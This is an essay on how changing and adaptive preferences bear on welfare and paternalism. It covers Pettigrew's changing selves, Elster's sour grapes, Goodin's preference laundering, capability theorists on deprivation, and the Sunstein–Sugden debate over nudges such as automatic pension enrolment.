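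Pettigrew thinks some weights are more reasonable than others. He would give more weight to selves who share more of our memories and experiences, and to those whose values are closer to our own. This prevents a later self from prevailing just because it has stronger preferences. Suppose the older Russian were ten times as passionate about his land. With fixed weights, his preference would prevail, but under Pettigrew's proposal his weight shrinks as his values move further from those of his younger self. The drawback is that the older self counts least when the two disagree most, which is when we most need a rule that considers both.

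In a review of Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* in *Philosophy of Science*, Burri (2022) objects that the rule offers little guidance, because as a matter of rationality it requires only that the weights add up to one. Pettigrew's own version of the Russian is Fernando, who can bind himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity. He knows that when he retires he would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should bind himself, since his present values are closer to him. Burri reverses the example with Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but knows that she will prefer the charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit herself to the portraits.

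Burri thinks it would be at least as reasonable for Fernanda to give more weight to her later values because they are morally better. Pettigrew's theory can accommodate this, since he never claimed to have listed every consideration that bears on the weights. But then the moral judgement settles the question before any averaging is done. Burri recommends Pettigrew's book anyway, and doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

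Economists might prefer to ask whether the winning self could compensate the losing one. In *Internalities and Paternalism*, Rasmusen (2012) gives the example of a person who values a vice at $5,000 and whose later self would pay $20,000 for him to abstain. A payment of $10,000 from the later self would leave both better off. Banning the vice is therefore an improvement under the compensation rule, which economists call the Kaldor-Hicks criterion when they apply it to different people, even if nobody makes the payment. Under the agreement rule, the earlier self must get the money for the ban to be an improvement.

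Suppose one point is worth 1,000 roubles to each of the Russian's two selves. If he is going to give everything away, the older man would pay up to 4,000 roubles to keep the house, and the young man would accept anything over 3,000. If he is going to keep everything, the young man would pay up to 5,000 to give away the fields, and the older man would accept anything over 4,000. So he should keep only the house, as he should with equal weights.

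But the older man will be rich if he keeps the land, and a rich man may value each point at 3,000 roubles. He would want 12,000 for the fields, more than the young man's 5,000, so he should keep everything. Pricing the points in roubles gives the older self three times the weight of the younger one. If he has already given the land away, he is poor and may be able to spare only 500 roubles a point. He can then offer 2,000 for the house, which is less than the young man's 3,000, so the gift should stand. Under this rule, we should keep whichever arrangement we start from.

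It is also hard for one self to pay the other. The young man can leave savings for his older self, but the older man can send money back only if the young one borrows and leaves him the debt. Rasmusen's argument for banning vices even when people discount the future at a constant rate depends on their being unable to borrow as much as they would like. He also points out that an earlier self who cares about the later one isn't necessarily better off taking the later one's money. And a socialist who calls his ideals essential to him may refuse to sell them at any price, which would leave no figure to use in the calculation.

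### Preferences about what to prefer

Perhaps we could settle the weights by asking the young Russian what sort of person he wants to be. He would rather be poor with his ideals than rich without them. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, agrees that such preferences are important. Someone committed to ending world poverty wants to keep caring about it, and a person who didn't mind what he valued would have no real commitments. So Voorhoeve distinguishes "limited" preferences, which rank situations while a person's tastes stay fixed, from "extended" preferences, which rank combinations of situations and tastes.

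A change in limited preferences causes difficulty only when extended preferences change too. A hedonist who used to want fish for her birthday and now wants steak has ranked everything by pleasure all along, so she can compare eating fish when she likes fish with eating steak when she likes steak.

Voorhoeve imagines a struggling artist who could become a successful banker with a banker's tastes. Each self scores combinations of a life and tastes, giving 1 to the best it can imagine and 0 to the worst. A score of 0.8 means that self would be indifferent between that combination and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best and a 20% chance of the worst.

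| | Judged by the artist | Judged by the banker |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling artist with an artist's tastes | 0.8 | (not given) |
| Successful banker with a banker's tastes | 0.3 | 1 |

If we judge each life by the extended preferences the artist has while living it, becoming a banker raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. But this ignores his wish to remain an artist, and it implies that helping him keep painting would benefit him less than pushing him into banking. If we judge both lives by the preferences he has as an artist, becoming a banker lowers his welfare to 0.3. Turning the contented banker back into an artist would then improve his life, even though he would hate it.

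We could also average the two sets of preferences, weighting each by how long he holds it. Suppose he is an artist for thirty years and then a banker for ten. Evening classes in art appreciation might then count as improving the banker's welfare, although he sees no value in them. Voorhoeve concludes that any such measure will either neglect a person's interest in shaping who he becomes or judge him by values that have become alien to him. Voorhoeve assumes that nobody coerced the man or unduly limited his options, so a test for adaptive preferences wouldn't help.

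In a review of Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Strohmaier (2021) suggests that readers may want more than the three pages Pettigrew spends on this higher kind of preference. If Voorhoeve is right, a longer discussion would not have made the appeal to such preferences succeed, because the older Russian also has views about what sort of person to be, and he is relieved to have grown up.

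Voorhoeve would replace preferences with a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise, including health, leisure, wealth, success in one's main endeavours, and whatever helps people keep or develop the values they want to have. Critics usually object that a common list doesn't fully respect each person's own view of her good. Voorhoeve replies that no measure based on preferences can do so either, once extended preferences change. The reply is fair, but the list doesn't settle the Russian's case, because someone still has to weigh the wealth he would have by keeping the estate against the success of the great project of his youth, which requires giving it away.

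### One man or two

Elster was wary of dividing people up in this way. His introduction to *The Multiple Self*, a 1986 collection of essays he edited, surveys what writers have meant by a divided self, from self-deception and weakness of will to successive selves like Parfit's. He advises against taking the idea very literally, except in pathological cases. There is normally just one person, who may have poorly coordinated beliefs and conflicting motives and has to sort them out. This is good advice for someone with two conflicting desires at the same time, but the Russian is wholeheartedly a socialist and later wholeheartedly a conservative, so he never holds both views at once and cannot reconcile them.

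How many selves we count also affects what we call paternalism. Parfit argues that we ought to stop people from doing to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others, which makes great imprudence a moral matter and not just a private one. He admits that the usual objections still apply, because people learn from their own mistakes and outsiders can't easily tell what those mistakes are. The argument fits Pollak's smoker fairly well, but a magistrate could also use it to cancel the young Russian's document, to protect the fifty-year-old landowner from a youth who is giving away his inheritance. Parfit could answer that the peasants' need justifies the gift, but he would then be taking the socialist's side about the land.

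The magistrate is acting paternalistically only if the younger and older man are one self, because he is then overruling the man for his own later good rather than preventing one self from harming another. The wife is not a paternalist in either case if she refuses her husband out of loyalty to the man she married or for the sake of the peasants, because she isn't acting for her husband's good. She would be a paternalist if she refused because she thought he would be happier without the land.

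## People content with little and those who would overrule them

The Russian's wife knew what her husband had wanted before he changed, so she could be loyal to his earlier self. People who have been poor all their lives may never have had other wants. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger until people from a government programme talked to them about it. They didn't think of themselves as malnourished, or of their surroundings as unhealthy, because they had never known anything else.

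The economist Amartya Sen pointed to a similar pattern in a 1944 health survey of widows and widowers in Singur, near Calcutta, taken the year after the great Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Widows were among the most deprived people in rural India, so it's hard to believe they were so much healthier than the men, but a planner who relied on the survey answers would have sent the doctors to the widowers.

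Sen and Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they can do and be, such as eat properly or read, rather than by how satisfied they are. Sen distrusts satisfaction because someone hungry, ill and homeless may have learned "to take pleasure in small mercies", as Ingrid Robeyns quotes him in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. What seems feasible affects what people "dare to desire".

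The women were calm partly because they didn't know they were malnourished, and an economist who counts only informed preferences can allow for that. But a woman could know exactly how ill the water makes her and still have stopped wanting anything better, and telling her the facts again wouldn't change that.

### Two bad options

Suppose a district can afford one water pump, and two villages are equally ill from dirty water. In the first village people constantly complain, and the pump would raise their total satisfaction by 80 on a cardinal scale. In the second they have given up expecting anything, and it would raise their satisfaction by only 20. If preferences count in full, the first village gets the pump. Next year the second village competes with another place where people still complain, and it loses again. The longer its people go without, the less they want and the weaker their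 claim becomes.

An official could correct for this by adding 70 to the second village's score, reasoning that its people would want the pump badly if they had grown up with clean water. He may well be right, but he chose the 70 himself, so he is now deciding what the villagers should want. If they ask for a temple instead, he can lower its score in the same way.

People can adapt their desires to having little. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* describes how philosophers deal with this by setting stricter requirements for the desires that count towards well-being. But the stricter the requirements, the easier it is for a government to override what people actually want.

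In a 1979 article on nuclear power, Elster considered how welfare might grow without economic growth. One way is to get rid of positional goods, such as having a bigger car than the neighbours. If everyone buys a bigger car to get ahead, nobody gets ahead, and all of them could save the money by agreeing to stop. They would be better off by the preferences they already have. Elster contrasted this with proposals to separate people's "real" needs from their "false" ones, which usually imply that people should want different things. He wrote that this "immediately raises the spectre of paternalism". He also warned against confusing needs that are social in their object, like the wish to outdo the neighbours, with needs that are social in their origin. Almost every need has a social origin, so this alone can't make a need false.

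### Discounting a want and overriding it

Three years later, in the 1982 essay that became part of *Sour Grapes*, Elster argued that the origin of a want does matter. In the book, he put the discussion of ethics under the heading "Sour grapes and social choice". The essay deals with which wants a theory of justice should count. It doesn't discuss when officials may stop people from acting or force them to act, and Elster never gives anyone permission to overrule people whose wants have adapted.

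Elster comes closest to supporting those who would overrule contented people when he claims that autonomy can matter more than satisfaction, as he thinks it did in the Industrial Revolution. An official might take this as a reason to make villagers more autonomous, even against their will. But Elster also condemns the deliberate manipulation of people's wants "out of hand on grounds of autonomy", so the official may not simply replace the villagers' wants with better ones. And since Elster has no full definition of an autonomous want, the official could not reliably tell which villagers' wants were not autonomous.

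So an adaptive want can't justify the constraint that produced it, but this alone doesn't settle whether coercion is justified. The vineyard owner can't defend his fence by saying that the fox doesn't like grapes. If he removes the fence, the fox can still walk past. Similarly, a pump in the second village doesn't force anyone to drink from it. Much of what deprived people lack is options, which others can offer without overruling them.

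Budget decisions are harder to judge. Suppose the district will pay for either a pump or a temple, and the villagers vote 90 to 10 for the temple. If the official builds the pump, he hasn't stopped any villager from doing anything, so it is doubtful that this is paternalism by Gerald Dworkin's definition. The 90 who voted for the temple would still have good reason to feel overruled. By Elster's argument, the official can say that the vote doesn't prove the temple is the just choice, but the argument doesn't show that the pump is. To show that, he needs another reason, perhaps that the village's children will drink the water and had no vote.

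### Approval that the intervention produced

Officials who go ahead anyway often expect people to thank them later. The political philosopher Robert Goodin relies partly on this expectation in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995). He thinks people will often eventually be grateful to a paternalist who has really helped them. Elections can then act as a check after the event, because voters judge what officials have done for them.

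The women in Andhra Pradesh seem to fit. After the programme they protested to the local government and asked for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, so their later selves presumably thought the programme was right. But Paul's lobotomy patients also approve of their operations, which raises the question of how much approval can prove when the intervention may have caused it.

Suppose we initially think a programme is as likely to be bad as good. If 90% of participants would approve of a good programme and 30% would approve of a bad one, then one participant's approval should raise our confidence that the programme is good from 50% to 75%. Now suppose the programme is so effective at changing people's wants that 90% would approve of it either way. One participant's approval should then leave our confidence at 50%, and so should the approval of 900 participants out of 1,000.

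The test, then, is whether the women would have complained if the programme had been bad. They probably would have complained about the water, because they cared about their children's health before anyone came to talk to them, and they could see whether the children were ill less often once the water was clean. Their judgement is less reliable on whether it was right to make them angry with the government, because the programme may have taught them the standards they now use to judge it.

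The same test applies to a government that leaves people alone. Before the programme, the women were content with their conditions partly because they lived in them, and they might have been just as content with worse water. A minister who says the villagers are happy as they are is also relying on approval that his own policy produced.

One could object that approval is part of what makes a life good, rather than evidence that it is good. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that we should ignore a person's attitude to lives she never had, and judge the life she does have by her attitude to it while she is living it. On this view, if the women like their new lives, it doesn't matter that the programme caused them to. But their earlier contentment then counts as well, and we have to ask which life they liked more. According to Nussbaum, the women became much more discontented after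 the programme, so they may have liked the old life more. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has the same objection Elster had to the cardinal utilitarian's view of industrial Britain.

### Preferences that change through argument

Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, looks for a way to improve people's preferences without having an official correct them. He begins by contrasting shopping with voting. Someone who buys cheap shoes mainly affects herself, so it makes sense to let her preference decide. Someone who votes is also choosing for other people, as the ninety who want the temple are deciding what the other ten will drink. Those people can reasonably object if her preference comes from spite or from having adapted to too little.

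A defender of simply adding up preferences might answer that the only alternative is censorship or paternalism, and that people who want power for themselves would take over any institution able to weed out bad preferences. Elster replies that there is a third possibility, which is Habermas's idea that citizens revise their own preferences through public discussion.

Public discussion is supposed to change preferences in two stages. A villager who wants the pump next to his own house can't give that reason at a public meeting, so he has to say that it should be near the school, or wherever most people can reach it. At first he may only be pretending to care about the others, but Elster, citing Pascal, says that people who keep up such a pretence tend to end up meaning it. Elster adds that if the villager changes only because it is uncomfortable to say one thing and think another, his new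 preference comes from the same mechanism as the fox's dislike of grapes. For the theory to work, the villager has to change because he heard a good argument.

Elster largely sympathizes with Habermas's view but raises seven objections, the first of which is about paternalism. He asks whether it would be "unwarranted interference" for the state to make people take part in discussion because discussion improves preferences. A supporter could say that anyone who wants a vote should do some work for it. Elster replies that if the purpose is to select people who care about politics, charging for the vote would do just as well. Discussion is needed only if it also makes them better judges. And in real societies, the people who meet a demanding standard of participation come disproportionately from privileged groups. At best they would decide paternalistically for everyone else, and at worst they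 would form an elite that wanted power and had little interest in the issues.

The second half of this objection seems stronger than the first. Making a villager attend a meeting is paternalistic only if the purpose is to do her good. If the purpose is to protect her neighbours from a careless vote, it is more like requiring a driving test. Elster's distinction between shopping and voting supports requiring attendance for the neighbours' sake. But a poor woman who works fourteen hours a day can't easily go to meetings, whatever the reason for requiring them, and a rule that took away her vote for staying at home would leave richer people to decide what she needs.

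Holding the meetings mainly for her benefit wouldn't help. Elster argues that political activity improves the people who take part only if they are trying to achieve something else. The Chartists, who campaigned for the vote in nineteenth-century Britain, gained self-respect because they thought they might actually win. Similarly, the women in Andhra Pradesh were protesting to get water, and may have gained confidence as a result.

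Several of his other objections concern what happens when people meet to decide. He repeats his 1982 points about limited time and the pull of the majority, and adds that he would have more confidence in a decision that some people had voted against than in a unanimous one. People in a group can reinforce each other's mistakes. Those who stand to gain from a plan also tend to believe whichever theory makes it the only way to serve the common good. For example, a landowner might sincerely believe that the only good place for a well is on his land.

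Habermas thinks that discussion will be fully free only when nobody dominates anyone else. But people with adapted wants are usually dominated by someone, so they would need the results of free discussion before they could begin it. Elster suggests that "irony, eloquence or propaganda" might be needed to make free discussion possible, and admits that these show less respect for the listener than an ideal discussion would. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with his condemnation of manipulation in 1982. If a charity uses propaganda to free village women from their low expectations and they are grateful, their gratitude has the weakness described above.

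### Laundering preferences

In *Laundering preferences*, first published in 1986, Goodin (1995) accepts what Elster's imagined opponent feared and defends a mild kind of censorship. He starts from malicious preferences. If only the amount of satisfaction counts, a sadist's pleasure is as good as a hungry person's meal. The usual remedy is to give people rights, which prevent certain outcomes however many people want them. Goodin calls this an output filter and prefers an input filter, which leaves some preferences out of the count to begin with. Suppose a parliament counts the wishes of people who want to humiliate a minority, and the minority's rights then save it. The state has still insulted the minority by treating those wishes as a reason.

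Goodin needs reasons for disregarding a preference that don't depend on an official's idea of the good. He finds five, nearly all of them within the person's own preferences. The last column of the table below applies them to a villager who doesn't want clean water.

| Ground for ignoring a preference | Example | Does it apply to the villager? |
|---|---|---|
| The person's choice doesn't show what she really prefers | Someone chooses without full information | Yes, if she doesn't know that the water makes people ill |
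| People would agree to give up such preferences if others did too | Neighbours stop meddling in each other's lives | No, since she isn't meddling |
| She wishes she didn't have it | A smoker keeps trying to stop | Only if she wishes she wanted more |
| Her other preferences imply a different one | A driver whose plans require good health won't wear a seat belt | Yes, if she wants her children to be healthy |
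| The reason for counting preferences doesn't extend to it | Sympathy can't oblige us to help a sadist hurt people | No |

So Goodin's method can help some contented people. If the villager wants healthy children but doesn't want the pump, an official can set aside the second preference for the sake of the first, which is also her own. This works best when her wants have adapted only in part. If adaptation has spread to all her attitudes, as Zimmerman warned it can, an official will have no preference of hers to appeal to.

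Goodin admits that the method is paternalistic, but thinks it is gentler because it relies on the person's own preferences and only ignores some of her votes or demands, without forcing her to do anything. In the village with one budget, though, ignoring ninety votes is enough to decide the outcome.

Elsewhere Goodin argues that officials may judge people's interests better than the people themselves when preferences have adapted, when the decision depends on probabilities, or when it concerns the distant future. A villager who has persuaded herself that she never wanted clean water might find it painful to admit otherwise, while an official would not. But officials have other reasons to misjudge. Villagers who want little are cheap to govern, so an official with a small budget may be very willing to believe they are content.

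He also finds that people launder their own preferences when they decide things together. Observers at village meetings in Thailand noted that people often voted differently on public works from how they had said they would, and that they gave more weight to the good of the community as the meetings went on. This is some evidence for the process Elster describes, though conformity could produce the same shift.

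Another of Goodin's examples is the risk of dying. On mid-century mortality figures, that risk alone would give a forty-year-old American reason to discount future benefits by about 0.4% a year, and an Indian of the same age by 2.15%. The American would then value a dam that pays off in fifty years at 82% of its eventual benefit, and the Indian at 35%. If governments used these private rates, they would invest least in the places where people die young, and deprivation would again be treated as a reason to leave people deprived. Goodin thinks the rates should not be used in public decisions, because a society outlives its members, and he points out that voters support projects that will pay off only after their deaths.

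### Giving people easier wants

Laundering preferences changes how an official counts them but leaves what people want unchanged. A government could also try to change what people want. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, distinguishes changing the facts to fit someone's preferences from changing the preferences to fit the facts. Zinke thinks changing preferences is sometimes right, but doubts that preference utilitarians can tell the good cases from the bad ones. If a pump costs twenty times as much as a preacher who would make the villagers content without it, preference utilitarians seem bound to hire the preacher.

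John Rawls thought that this kind of utilitarian treats people as "bare persons", who would drop any aim or attachment if they expected more satisfaction from another. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses this idea and a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Arneson. In it, Arneson loves his partner Sam, his family and friends, philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would replace these attachments with tastes that are easier to satisfy, such as a taste for mass-market television. He would get more of what he wanted for the rest of his life, but hardly anyone thinks he should take the pill.

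Brian Barry, in *Utilitarianism and Preference Change* (1989), discusses the same essay by Rawls and illustrates the problem with a comic film. An unsuccessful songwriter makes a pact with the Devil for success. The Devil puts him into the body of a famous rock star, while somebody else takes over his house and his wife. The songwriter complains that this isn't what he bargained for, and Barry thinks he is absolutely right, since he had wanted everything to stay the same except that his songs would be hits. A villager who wanted water and got a taste for sermons instead could make a similar complaint, if she still remembered wanting the water.

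In his reply, *Actual Preferences, Actual People* (1991), Goodin tries to meet the difficulty from within utilitarianism. He agrees that it would be odd to maximise the satisfaction of wants without regard to the people who have them. Utilitarians should care about how people's lives go, including whether they complete their projects, and so should try to produce happy people rather than happiness as such. He also compares creating a want in order to satisfy it with creating a person in order to make them happy, since in both cases something has to come into existence before there is anything to satisfy. Utilitarians could avoid having to create more and more people by maximising average instead of total welfare, but Goodin finds this arbitrary because the only reason for it is to protect the people who already exist.

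Averages don't help much with wants either. Suppose the villager has four wants and satisfies two of them, and the preacher gives her six more that she satisfies easily. She now satisfies eight out of ten, a higher number and a higher proportion, but she still has no clean water. Goodin's emphasis on projects helps more because it draws attention to what she was already trying to do. If she is trying to bring up her children and run a small weaving business, being ill every month interferes with both, whether or not she has ever wanted a pump. This emphasis helps less with projects she never formed. If nobody in her village has learned to read, she may have no plan that illiteracy interferes with.

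### Who is really content?

Before asking whether to respect a contented person's preference, we have to find out whether she has it. In her 2011 account, as Robeyns sets it out, the philosopher Serene Khader calls a preference adaptive if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and we don't think she would have formed it in better ones. Elster defines adaptive preferences only by the process that forms them. Khader adds a standard, flourishing, that doesn't come from the person herself. She keeps it vague and limited to basic matters, such as food and health, because people from different cultures mostly agree on these.

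Khader is also one of the strongest critics of people who apply the idea carelessly. She warns outsiders of three mistakes. In the village, they might blame a woman's psychology when the problem is a lack of options, for instance when she keeps her daughter at home because there is no safe road to the school. They might miss a trade-off, as when she eats less so that her sons will look after her later. Or they might fail to recognise a good life because it doesn't resemble their own.

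Uma Narayan discussed such a trade-off in 2002, drawing on Patricia Jeffery's study of women in the Pirzada community of Old Delhi, who lived in seclusion and wore the veil. The women complained that the veil was hot and uncomfortable and that seclusion had cut short their education. They also saw the veil as a mark of propriety that gave them a higher standing than other women, and they knew that giving it up would damage their families' reputation and their chances of marriage. They had weighed all this and could explain their reasoning, which an observer would overlook by calling their preference adaptive. Recording only that they "preferred" the veil would also leave out their complaints.

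Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, disputes the wider conclusion that critics such as Khader draw from adaptation. Khader thinks that if satisfying preferences were the goal of development, we would have a duty to satisfy people's "deformed preferences" too. Baber has long defended preference utilitarianism against this charge, arguing that most of the women in these examples prefer their conditions only to the alternatives they have, not to something better. A woman who accepts a small share of the food to avoid a quarrel would take a full plate if there were enough for everyone, so she is badly off by her own preferences. This seems right about many people, including the women in Old Delhi. It's less convincing about someone who can no longer imagine the full plate, since her answer, if asked about it, may reflect the same low expectations.

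It is unclear how common such people are, and Robeyns cites two researchers who reached different conclusions. Tania Burchardt analysed a study of people born in Britain in 1970 and found that their stated aspirations depended on their social background. Among sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who did. Burchardt considers this unjust, though some of those who left may have had good reasons to want a wage. David Clark, who works on development, thinks the evidence gives "only limited support" to claims about adaptation and is often hard to interpret.

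Nussbaum's account is more likely than Khader's to classify preferences as adaptive when they are not. Nussbaum has a list of central capabilities, and she regards people as having adaptive preferences when injustice, ignorance or unreflective habit has led them not to want something on it. Someone who disagrees with the list after thinking about it can then be mistaken for someone whose preferences are deformed. Terlazzo argues that the account provides for one kind of respect for people but not another, and that a satisfactory account would provide for both.

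Khader proposes that a development worker who suspects that a preference is adaptive should treat this as a suspicion and first try to understand how the preference affects the basic flourishing of the people who hold it. If the worker still thinks it is adaptive, she discusses it with them, and they look for a way to change things together. Ina Conradie worked somewhat like this with women in a South African township. A worker who follows this approach arrives with a theory about other people's wants, which may be condescending, but if she does nothing without their agreement, she isn't a paternalist by Dworkin's definition.

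Her theory may also be wrong. If the mothers in the village say that the road to school is dangerous, she should stop asking about their aspirations and get the road repaired. If they say that girls have no use for reading, she can argue with them and invite women from the next village who learned to read as adults. If they still disagree, she might ask the government to open the school and require the girls to attend. That would overrule the mothers, but it wouldn't be paternalism towards them, because their preference is about their daughters' lives.

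## The employee enrolled in a pension by default

A government that requires girls to go to school takes a decision away from their mothers. Governments and employers can also influence a decision without taking it away, by choosing what happens if the person does nothing. With automatic enrolment, an employer puts new employees into a pension plan and deducts contributions from their pay unless they opt out. In a traditional plan, employees join only if they sign up. Employees can choose whether to save under either plan, but many more save under automatic enrolment.

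The United Kingdom, Italy, New Zealand and several other countries have introduced automatic enrolment nationally. American law now requires it in most new 401(k) plans, which are retirement accounts offered by employers. An employee enrolled this way may never have thought about a pension but may be glad to have one two years later. If she is glad only because she was enrolled, it is unclear whether her approval shows that she is better off.

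### How much more people save

In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) compared employees hired before and after a company introduced automatic enrolment. The later group was much more likely to save. Many of them also kept the contribution rate and investment fund the company had picked, although few of the earlier employees had chosen that combination. Madrian and Shea attributed this partly to inertia. In a passage that Econlib (2011) quotes, they warned that after a few years defaults might even lower total saving in the plan, compared with making employees decide for themselves.

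Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, followed employees for five years at nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, between 2005 and 2011. The policies applied only to new employees, so the researchers could compare 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each employee, they calculated the constant saving rate that would have produced the amount she actually built up, after withdrawals, at a 5% annual return.

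In the full calculation, these policies raise saving by 0.6% of income. An estimate that used only the first year and assumed that most people accept the yearly increases would be 2.6%. For someone earning $40,000, the full calculation gives $240 a year instead of $1,040.

Much of the early gain disappears because employees in traditional plans sign up or raise their contributions later. Many people also leave their jobs before they are entitled to keep all the employer's contributions, and employees who leave withdraw 42% of the money in their accounts. In a larger group of 21 firms with automatic increases, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase, and 29% the third. The sample of nine firms is small, and the long-run figure relies on the assumption that people behave the same way in every later job. But *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025), which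 used data from over 100 American plans and a British survey, also found that the effect shrank over time. It was large after twelve months but modest after thirty-six, though automatic enrolment did make saving less unequal.

A bigger pension also doesn't always mean more saving overall. Choukhmane and Christopher Palmer studied a gradual rise in Britain's minimum pension contributions from 2% to 8% of salary. People paid for only a third of the increase by spending less, and for the rest by borrowing more and saving less elsewhere.

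The default probably doesn't make many people want to save. Choukhmane estimates that the time and bother of changing a pension choice are about as bad for an employee as losing $250. She may therefore stay in a plan she doesn't want if being in it is less than $250 worse for her than being out. Choi and colleagues also report Choukhmane's finding that people enrolled automatically in one job are less likely to save in the next if they have to sign up. We would expect the opposite if the default had given them a taste for saving, although some may have felt that they had already saved enough. Unlike the labourer who came to prefer the city, many of these employees probably still mean to leave the plan and keep putting it off.

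### Better off by whose judgement?

Automatic enrolment is a standard example of a nudge, a way of presenting a choice that steers people without removing any options. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in *Nudge* (2008). They wrote that nudges should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". This standard is meant to stop planners from steering people towards whatever the planners value.

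It doesn't settle when people should do the judging. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, considers their judgements before the nudge, their judgements afterwards, and the judgements they would make if they had all the relevant information and no biases. He works through a series of imaginary people, including these three:

| | Before the nudge | After the nudge | With the opposite default |
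|---|---|---|---|
| Edna, whose university enrols her in a pension | Wants to join but hasn't got round to it | Is glad to be in | Still hasn't joined, and is a little embarrassed |
| George, whose electricity supplier switches him from coal to wind | Is content with coal | Is content with wind | Is content with coal |
| Mary, whose default health plan is the expensive Gold one | Has no clear preference | Prefers Gold | Prefers the cheaper Bronze plan |

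Edna's case is easy because she wanted to join all along and the nudge got her to do it. Sunstein says the same of people who recognise that they have a self-control problem, such as a smoker who has been trying to quit and manages it after seeing graphic warnings on the packet. He wanted to stop beforehand and is glad afterwards. He disagrees only while reaching for a cigarette, when he is in much the same position as Ulysses during the song.

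Mary's case is harder because she prefers neither plan before the nudge, and afterwards prefers whichever one she has. Suppose a colleague of Edna's has never thought about how much to save, and would be content with a default contribution of either 3% or 6% of her pay. We can't choose between the two defaults by asking her, either before or after she is enrolled.

That leaves the judgement of an imagined, undistorted self. If the colleague doesn't know that her employer will add 50 cents to every dollar she saves, we can reasonably ask what she would do if she knew. But full information and perfect self-control don't determine how much she should care about her life at seventy. An undistorted employee could choose 3% or 6%, depending on how patient we imagine her to be, just as Pollak's smoker could choose to smoke if he were impatient enough.

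Sunstein doesn't adopt one of the three judgements for every case. When people's earlier preferences are clear and the nudge leaves them unchanged, he goes by those preferences. In cases like Mary's, he thinks the standard rules out nudges whose results people would dislike, but may leave several acceptable ones. To choose among those, he says, "there is no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis". A planner would have to study directly how well people's lives go, or look at what informed people usually pick when they have to make an active choice.

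Active choices are a helpful but limited guide for pensions. The employees in traditional plans who gradually raised their contributions are some evidence that people want to save more than they do at first. But people who never get round to choosing may differ from those who do. For instance, they may be poorer and need the money now.

Sunstein also sees that a planner could meet the standard by changing what people want. He imagines Gretchen, who knowingly eats high-calorie lunches and enjoys them. Her employer rearranges the cafeteria so that salad is easier to reach, and soon she enjoys salad just as much. Sunstein recalls the last lines of George Orwell's *1984*, in which the hero comes to love Big Brother, and cites Elster's *Sour Grapes*. He doesn't use Elster's account of adaptive preferences, and says only that if we care about subjective welfare, it matters a great deal whether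 people approve of the outcome afterwards.

Elster's ideas partly support Sunstein. Elster would find Gretchen's and the employee's new preferences less suspect than the fox's dislike of grapes, because Gretchen can still get the old lunch and the employee can still leave the pension plan. But their approval is weak evidence if they would have approved of any nudge.

### Is there a hidden preference to find?

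The economist Robert Sugden had started this exchange a year earlier. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), he argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two senses of "as judged by themselves".

In one sense, it refers to a preference that someone acknowledges even while failing to act on it. Thaler once took away a bowl of cashew nuts that his dinner guests were eating too fast, and they thanked him. Sugden accepts that the guests wanted this, but doubts that such cases are common enough to justify most nudges. A man who has eaten fatty food for years, and sincerely believes that his diet is sensible, isn't struggling with temptation. An expert who steers this man towards vegetables is relying on his own judgement, even if it is better than the man's.

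In the other sense, the phrase refers to what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Sugden, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux think this assumes an "inner rational agent", with stable and consistent preferences, inside a shell of psychological error. They see no good psychological evidence for such an agent. Economists who rely on it define the true preference as whatever is left after removing the errors, but they have no independent way to identify the errors. Even someone who makes no errors may be influenced by how a cafeteria displays its food. If she is hungry and likes cake and fruit equally, it is sensible for her to take the nearer one, and she has no deeper preference that the manager could use to decide which to put in front.

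Sugden also thinks that paternalists often decide first what is good for people and then infer that those who choose otherwise have made a mistake. Thaler and Sunstein argue that obesity is bad for people and infer that many overweight people must be choosing badly, without showing what mistake any of them has made. Similarly, an official who thinks that young people ought to save for a pension may conclude that those who don't must be biased, and then claim to be carrying out their real wishes.

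Sunstein answers that he and Thaler never meant to escape the charge of paternalism. They accept a mild form of it, directed at people's means and not their ends, and use the standard to limit it. He compares a nudge to satellite navigation, which is better than the driver at finding a route to the driver's chosen destination. Sugden replies that if all expert help is paternalistic, including a car mechanic's, the word no longer means much.

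They also disagree about how many people want help with self-control. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70% agreed that they had some self-control problem. Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, objects that the question covered every part of life and problems of any size, and that it began by telling people that many others had such a problem. He would rather see how many people use devices that restrict them. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a "panic button" that locked gamblers out of their accounts for a time, and users locked about 3,000 accounts a week. That weekly rate of one in 900 is weak evidence that few people want to be restrained, because if each lock involved a different account, nearly 6% of users would press the button in a year, and some of the others presumably have no gambling problem.

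Sugden's best argument is that a person's judgement can keep changing after the nudge. Sunstein imagines Thomas, who is unsure about an operation and will be happy with whatever his doctor recommends. Sugden points out that Thomas might look at a medical website just before the operation, see the risks presented differently, and wish he had refused. On Sugden's view, Thomas's preferences depend on context, and the doctor supplied one context among many rather than a new preference. Similarly, an employee may be delighted with her pension when the annual statement arrives, and resent it a week later when she can't afford to repair her car. Letting her later self decide would then not settle whether the pension is good for her, because her later judgements conflict.

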